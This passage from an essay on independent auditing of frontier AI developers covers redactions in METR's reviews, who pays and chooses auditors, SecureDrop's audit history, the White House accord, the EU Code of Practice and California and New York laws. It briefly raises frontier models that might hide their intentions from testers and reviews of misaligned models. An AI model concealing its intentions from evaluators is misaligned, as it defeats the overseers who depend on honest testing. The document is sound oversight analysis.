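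Readers still have to take part of METR's conclusion on trust. METR's main public analysis used a score that combines results from many benchmarks. As Brinsa recounts, the score had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Outsiders can therefore see that the benchmarks are compatible with anything from almost no speedup to nearly a threefold one, but not all the evidence that led most of METR's team to settle on about twofold.

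METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up.

As responsible scaling officer, McCandlish has a say in whether a report must get an outside review. Under Anthropic's policy, he, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can declare a report "significantly redacted", which is one of the two conditions for a mandatory review. The trust is more independent than the other three, which are part of the company's management or board.

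Sometimes the reviewer's statement is reassuring. After METR published its evaluation of GPT-5, staff member Lucas Sato listed what METR had removed: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report to OpenAI. He said none of this affected METR's conclusions. Readers have to trust him on that, but they know what kinds of material are missing.

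A reviewer may not mention every redaction. In its May 2026 report on four companies, METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. The companies had also removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR didn't mark these individually. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, partly because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. This was probably a sensible compromise for a pilot, and METR disclosed it, but an unmarked passage in the report may still be incomplete.

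### Who can change the reviewer's text?

Developers can also control what reviewers publish, and their rights have varied a lot from one project to another.

| Publication | What the developer could do | What readers know about the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside assessments for OpenAI, under its 2025 terms | Check the text for confidentiality and accuracy, and approve or refuse publication | Varies by assessor |
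| METR's report on four companies, May 2026 | Redact or anonymize its own non-public information, and comment on a draft | METR mentioned only highly relevant cuts |
| METR's summary on Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Review and edit METR's draft | METR signed off on the final text |
| METR's misalignment review, October 2026 | Veto the review or redact any part | No redactions; minor changes after Anthropic's comments |
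| METR's assessment of research acceleration, November 2026 | Redact non-public information | METR described the important cuts |

The developer is usually the best judge of whether a sentence reveals a secret. The assessor should also ask it to point out factual mistakes. But if the developer must approve the text as accurate, it could delay a correct but unwelcome finding by disputing it. OpenAI says it tries to enable publication, and assessors including METR and Apollo Research have published their work after its review, though its published contract terms still require written approval.

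A better rule would let the developer remove confidential information, but only comment on claims it considers inaccurate. If the developer and the assessor still disagreed, the assessor could print the developer's objection next to the finding. X41 and the foundation did something close to this in 2026, when they discussed the severity of two findings and publicly recorded the changes.

The arrangement for Claude Mythos 5.1 gave Anthropic more influence over the wording. METR (2026) drafted a summary for the system card, the document that Anthropic publishes with a new model, and Anthropic could then edit the summary. METR accepted the final version and disclosed this process. But readers can't see what Anthropic changed, and METR may have accepted a different emphasis from the one it would have chosen.

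Reviewers also have to show that they can keep secrets, or developers will have a good excuse to show them less. METR (2026) sorts the information it holds into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted even within METR. Precautions like these make it easier to give a reviewer the full report, but they don't settle how much of it the public should see.

### Four ways to publish

| What the developer publishes | What an outsider could check | Who decides what to cut |
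| --- | --- | --- |
| Full text | The evidence, the reasoning and what the auditors left out | Nobody, but the developer chooses what to put in the safety case |
| Redacted text with the reviewer's statement | The visible part of the argument, and the reviewer's opinion of the rest | The developer, while the reviewer comments |
| Summary | The conclusion, and perhaps how the auditors reached it | Whoever writes or approves the summary |
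| Full text after a delay | Whether the earlier claims were honest and well supported | The developer at first, unless it agreed to a release date |

Full publication works for SecureDrop and would suit some AI systems, such as a weak model whose weights are already public. Outsiders could then run the tests themselves. For the most capable models, a strict rule of full publication would give developers a reason to leave their most sensitive evidence out of the safety case, and the auditors might never see it.

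If the report is redacted for publication, the reviewer can still see that evidence. Suppose M's developer redacts how M's hacking score changed as testers improved their prompts. The reviewer could write that the redacted results make the 10-point allowance for better prompts less convincing. An outsider would then know not to rely on M's 8-point safety margin, without learning anything about the prompts. If the reviewer said only that the developer had made "some redactions", the outsider would learn almost nothing.

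A summary is the easiest version to publish, but it is also the easiest to slant. The foundation's 2015 announcement, for example, misled readers by not mentioning that some of iSEC's "solutions" were to accept the risk. A good summary at least describes the work behind it. METR's summary on Mythos 5.1 says that METR could query the model for ten business days and received Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, so a reader can roughly judge how thorough the assessment was.

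Delayed release comes too late to help people decide whether to use a model, but the prospect of it gives developers and reviewers a reason to be honest now. The developer could publish a cryptographic hash of each hidden section with the redacted report, so that anyone could check that a section released later had not been changed. Separate hashes would let the developer release an expired test without also releasing a description of a dangerous technique.

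Developers should probably combine the redacted report with delayed release. Alongside the reviewer's statement, each redaction would have either a date for reconsidering it or an explanation of why it has none. Setting a date would also avoid the open-ended wait that OSSEC's users had.

Someone still has to settle disputes about what to cut. A developer will tend to cut too much, and a reviewer who depends on the developer for access may hesitate to object, as METR did in its pilot. Even under Anthropic's new terms, METR can say publicly that a redaction is unjustified but can't publish the redacted material. For an important dispute, it would be better if a third party that both sides trusted could read the passage and decide.

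## Who requires the audit, and who chooses and pays the auditor?

Nobody required SecureDrop's maintainers to have it audited, and other organizations often paid for the audits. Frontier AI developers still mostly choose their own reviewers. The European Union comes closest to requiring an outside check of each new model, while California and New York mainly require developers to disclose what they do. Six US companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, but their agreement does not specify who qualifies as an outside auditor.

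### Who paid for SecureDrop's audits

The New York Times paid for Trail of Bits' 2020 audit of the workstation, according to SecurityWeek. The Times used SecureDrop itself, so it had good reason to want the auditors to find any problems that could expose its sources.

Freedom of the Press Foundation had even less control over the 2018 audit of the main system. It says Leviathan Security undertook the audit "independently" on behalf of Sofwerx, an organization that helps US Special Operations Command find new technology. An outsider can commission an audit like this because SecureDrop's code is public. No outsider could do the same with a frontier AI developer, because the auditor would need the company's permission to see almost anything that matters.

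The Open Technology Fund, a nonprofit that Congress funds to support tools against censorship and surveillance, has also paid for SecureDrop audits. Outside funding like this lets a small nonprofit hire auditors it might not otherwise be able to afford, and the auditor doesn't depend on the client for its fee.

Its drawbacks are that whoever pays can influence what the auditors look at, and that the money can stop. In March 2025 the federal agency that passes money on to the Open Technology Fund tried to end the fund's grant, and the fund had to sue. The foundation's 2014 promise didn't come with a budget, which may help explain the long gaps between server audits, though this is a guess.

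### Fresh eyes or familiar ones?

In 2014 Freedom of the Press Foundation promised that a different team would audit each major version. A year later it went back to iSEC, explaining that iSEC already knew the code and the repairs the developers had made after its previous audit. This didn't strictly break the promise, because the new audit accompanied a minor release. Each of the five audits since then has had a new auditor, so eight teams have done the nine audits.

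Rehiring iSEC suited the job, which was to check what had changed since the last audit. A new firm would have spent part of its two weeks learning how the system worked.

People usually worry that a returning auditor will repeat its earlier assumptions. It may also be reluctant to report an old flaw, since that would mean admitting it had missed it before. iSEC probably did miss the installer flaw in 2015, but a new firm could easily have assumed, too, that the servers checked every signature.

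The scope of SecureDrop's audits usually changed along with the auditor, so its history can't show whether new auditors find more problems than returning ones.

Financial auditing rules are a compromise that lets auditors stay for several years before a change is required. In the US, the partner who leads a public company's audit must be replaced after five years, but the firm can stay. EU law generally requires large listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, with some extensions.

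An auditor's familiarity is worth more in frontier AI because there is much more to learn. METR has reviewed five of Anthropic's arguments, so it could notice when the company relied on a staff survey for the second time. But if METR has a blind spot, all five reviews probably share it. A developer could keep one team for most of the work and have a different organization review one part of the safety case each year. If that organization found something serious that the regular team had missed, the developer would know it had relied on one group for too long.

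### Who pays the people who check AI models?

Donations provide most of METR's funding. It has said it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and credits for running them. In 2024 it received about $17 million through The Audacious Project, which brings together large donors. Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute also test models, with public funding.

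Other assessors accept fees. OpenAI says it offers to compensate all its outside assessors, either with money or by covering the cost of using its models, and that some decline on principle. It says payment never depends on the results. That policy removes the most direct financial pressure, but an assessor that wants to be hired again still has a reason to please the company.

A reviewer that refuses fees is still not fully independent, because it relies on the developer for access to evidence. If Anthropic ended METR's access, METR would keep its donors' money but could no longer see the evidence it reviews. Assessors that take fees depend on developers for both funding and access.

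A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that how auditors are paid can matter a lot. Factories there had to have their pollution measured by private auditors, whom they chose and paid themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher.

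For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. Auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less.

The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the central fund. Pollution is also easier to measure again than the strength of a safety argument. Still, a similar scheme could work for parts of a safety case. Developers could pay into a common fund that assigns the auditors, and a second team could rerun a random sample of the tests. Assigning auditors at random would be much harder while only a few organizations can do the work.

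Brundage and colleagues' proposal for frontier AI auditing recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships with developers, and that standard contract terms make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. It also recommends a cooling-off period for people moving between developers and auditors, and that the field explore ways to fund audits that rely less on direct payments from the audited company.

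Cooling-off periods would shrink the pool of qualified auditors at first, because many of the people who understand frontier models well enough to audit them learned how at a frontier developer. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, as did Miles Brundage. Disclosure would exclude fewer people and could start immediately.

### How Anthropic chooses its reviewers

Under Anthropic's policy, at least one reviewer is supposed to examine its risk reports once its models are highly capable. In a summary of its plans, Anthropic describes the reviewer it wants as "expert, experienced, credible, candid and disinterested". Most of these qualities are matters of judgment, so it matters who decides whether a reviewer has them.

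Until April 2026, the policy left the choice of reviewers to Anthropic. According to the company's log of changes, version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust approve Anthropic's choice and request a review itself, and required the company to brief the trust regularly. The trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board, and its members may not directly hold the company's stock. It is therefore better placed than management to reject a reviewer who seems too friendly to the company.

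The power to approve is weaker than the power to appoint because Anthropic still proposes the names, and the trust might hesitate to reject a mediocre candidate if nobody better is available. The company also provides the briefings, so the trust may not hear about a problem that management hasn't noticed or doesn't want to raise. If the trust could hire a reviewer directly, with a budget that management didn't control, it would have a second source of information.

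Anthropic can also rewrite these rules. It revised the third version of its policy four times between February and July 2026, each time publishing the new text with a description of the changes. SecureDrop's maintainers left no such record when they changed their audit rule.

Anthropic doesn't regard its own arrangement as ideal. A reviewer hired by one company has no authority over that company's competitors. Anthropic writes that the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers, deciding which companies have to make a safety argument and whether each argument is good enough. Until such oversight exists, Anthropic suggests that auditors and standards bodies could play a similar role by agreement.

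### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's name for AI. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of protection that the two-page document asks for:

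- Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into computer systems.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator who also assesses whether the controls work.
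- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

US public companies handle their accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee. The resemblance may partly reflect the background of Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs the task force putting the accord into practice. He used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees company accounts.

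For financial audits, though, the law does a lot to keep the outside auditor independent. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron scandal, requires a public company's audit committee to hire the auditor and set the auditor's pay. It also bars the auditor from selling the same client certain other services, such as designing its financial systems. A separate body inspects the auditing firms.

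As Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*, the accord has no equivalent rules. It doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessment, what independence means, or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter requirements for auditors, but readers can check her criticism against the accord's text.

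The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies and the task force agreed on some on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. Each company is supposed to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

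As Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline. A company could keep its December promise by signing a contract and still have no audit a year later. SecureDrop's promise was stricter in this respect, because it tied the end of the audit to a release.

The order of the deadlines could also cause trouble. The companies have to hire their auditors at least a month before the deadline for the standards the auditors will presumably check. The auditors could help by pointing out early that a proposed standard is too vague to test, but a company might also ask its auditor to help write the standards. Desai warns that a firm's objectivity deserves scrutiny if the firm helped design the controls it is assessing.

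It isn't clear what the auditors will do. In September the companies agreed that an outsider would assess whether their controls were working, which is close to a compliance review. According to the White House's December statement, they will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which could include testing the models. An auditor could assess the controls well without asking whether the company's argument about catastrophic risk makes sense.

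Nobody can take a company to court for ignoring the accord. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves, according to Mascellino. The signers accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. For now, the accord mostly adds public pressure, because journalists can ask six companies on January 1 which auditor they have hired, and a company without an answer will look bad.

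### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models could pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The company must test the model and reduce the risks, but it may do the testing itself.

The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, goes further. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Under its safety and security chapter, signers have qualified independent outsiders evaluate the model, in addition to running their own tests. A company doesn't need outside evaluators if the new model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already been through the process. It also doesn't need them if it looked early enough and found no one qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty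 when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of a proper search.

The company sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model that explains why the risks are acceptable, much like a safety case. The company has to include the outside evaluators' reports and update its own if something seriously undermines the reasoning. The Code's examples include further training, new tools and more computing power per answer. Under that rule, the developer of the invented model M from earlier would have to review the January tool and the March training run. It would also have to review the February run that made M refuse fewer requests, provided it noticed the change.

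Under the Code, the AI Office gets the full report, while the public gets a summary only when publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The outside evaluators mainly test the model and don't have to review the company's whole argument, where METR found most of the problems at Anthropic.

Signing the Code is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. But the Act applies to every company that offers such models in the EU, and one that doesn't follow the Code must show that it complies in some other way. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model, have it withdrawn from the market, or appoint independent experts of its own choosing to evaluate it.

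### California and New York

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, places its main duties on frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million. They have to publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to assess those risks and the safeguards against them. When they release a new model, they also have to publish a report that summarizes their risk assessments and describes how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

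The law also requires a report for a "substantially modified" version of an existing model. Each company decides what that means, but it must explain in its framework how it decides. SecureDrop's maintainers did not have to explain what they meant by "major code changes".

SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the framework they publish, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. So if a company commits in its framework to outside review of every new model, it is legally required to have that review done. A company can change its framework, but it must publish and justify any important change within 30 days.

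The drawback is that a company takes on legal risk by making a precise promise but very little by making a vague one. The size of the penalty also matters, since a million dollars is comparable to what Brundage and colleagues estimate a moderately thorough audit would cost, and is tiny next to the revenue from a new frontier model.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, doesn't require an outside audit either. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. Developers will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and publish annual reports. The office could become important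 because financial regulators are used to examining reluctant companies.

| Arrangement | Is an outside assessment required? | What counts as a new or modified model? | What must be published? | What is enforceable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SecureDrop's 2014 promise | Yes, before each major version | A new major version number, which the foundation assigns | The audit results | Nothing |
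| White House accord | Yes, of the company's controls, but with no finishing date | No definition | Nothing specified; auditors report to a board committee | Nothing |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, an evaluation of the model, with two exceptions | Any change that seriously undermines the reasoning about risk | A summary, if necessary to assess or reduce risks | The AI Act behind it, with fines of up to 3% of revenue or €15 million |
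| California's SB 53 | No, but the company must disclose its use of outsiders | A new or "substantially modified" model, under the company's own published test | The company's framework, and a report with each such model | The duties to publish and to follow the framework, at up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | Similar duties, at up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

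None of these arrangements combines the four parts of SecureDrop's promise with a penalty for breaking it. The EU has the best trigger and the strongest penalties, but most of what the evaluators write goes only to the AI Office. California makes companies publish more and keep their commitments, but lets them decide whether to promise an audit. A company that follows both could fill some of the gaps by committing in its California framework to publish the outside evaluations it already needs in Europe.

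### Are there enough auditors?

By a rough calculation, reviewing the six companies in the White House accord would take about 12 people working full-time. This assumes that each company has two full reviews a year and that each review covers three arguments, about misaligned models, automated research and weapons, for a total of 36 arguments a year. The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months for one argument, so 36 would take about 144 person-months.

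METR's review of automated research at Anthropic was more thorough and lasted about eleven weeks. If a team of six worked on it full-time, which is an assumption, it took about 15 person-months. At that rate, the six companies would need about 45 people. Short checks before each release, training and management would add to that number.

Even 45 is a small number next to the thousands of people who work for these companies. It is hard to find people with the right skills and no stake in the result. Desai observes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and assurance professionals know how to examine a company's controls and evidence, but neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything. Developers want to hire the same technical experts, and a nonprofit will struggle to match what they pay.

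The December deadline makes this harder. If a company had opened a 20-business-day public call, like the one in the EU's Code, the day after the White House announcement, the call would still have been open on December 31. The companies had known since September that they would need an auditor, so some may have started earlier. But many will probably turn to organizations that already work with them, or to large auditing firms with little experience of frontier models.

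Accounting firms are starting to adapt. The main US accountants' association and a company called AIUC recently announced a joint service that combines a standard examination of a company's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Desai calls this promising. It could help businesses decide which AI agents to buy, but checking an ordinary agent falls far short of judging whether a frontier model could hide its intentions from its testers.

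A strict requirement could backfire while qualified auditors are scarce. If every company needed a favorable audit before each release, weak auditing firms would find plenty of customers, and most readers couldn't tell a rushed audit from a careful one. The EU's exception for companies that can't find an evaluator avoids this problem, but it also rewards companies for not looking hard. Regulators could narrow the exception by publishing a list of qualified evaluators, so that a company claiming to have found none would have to explain why it chose nobody on the list.
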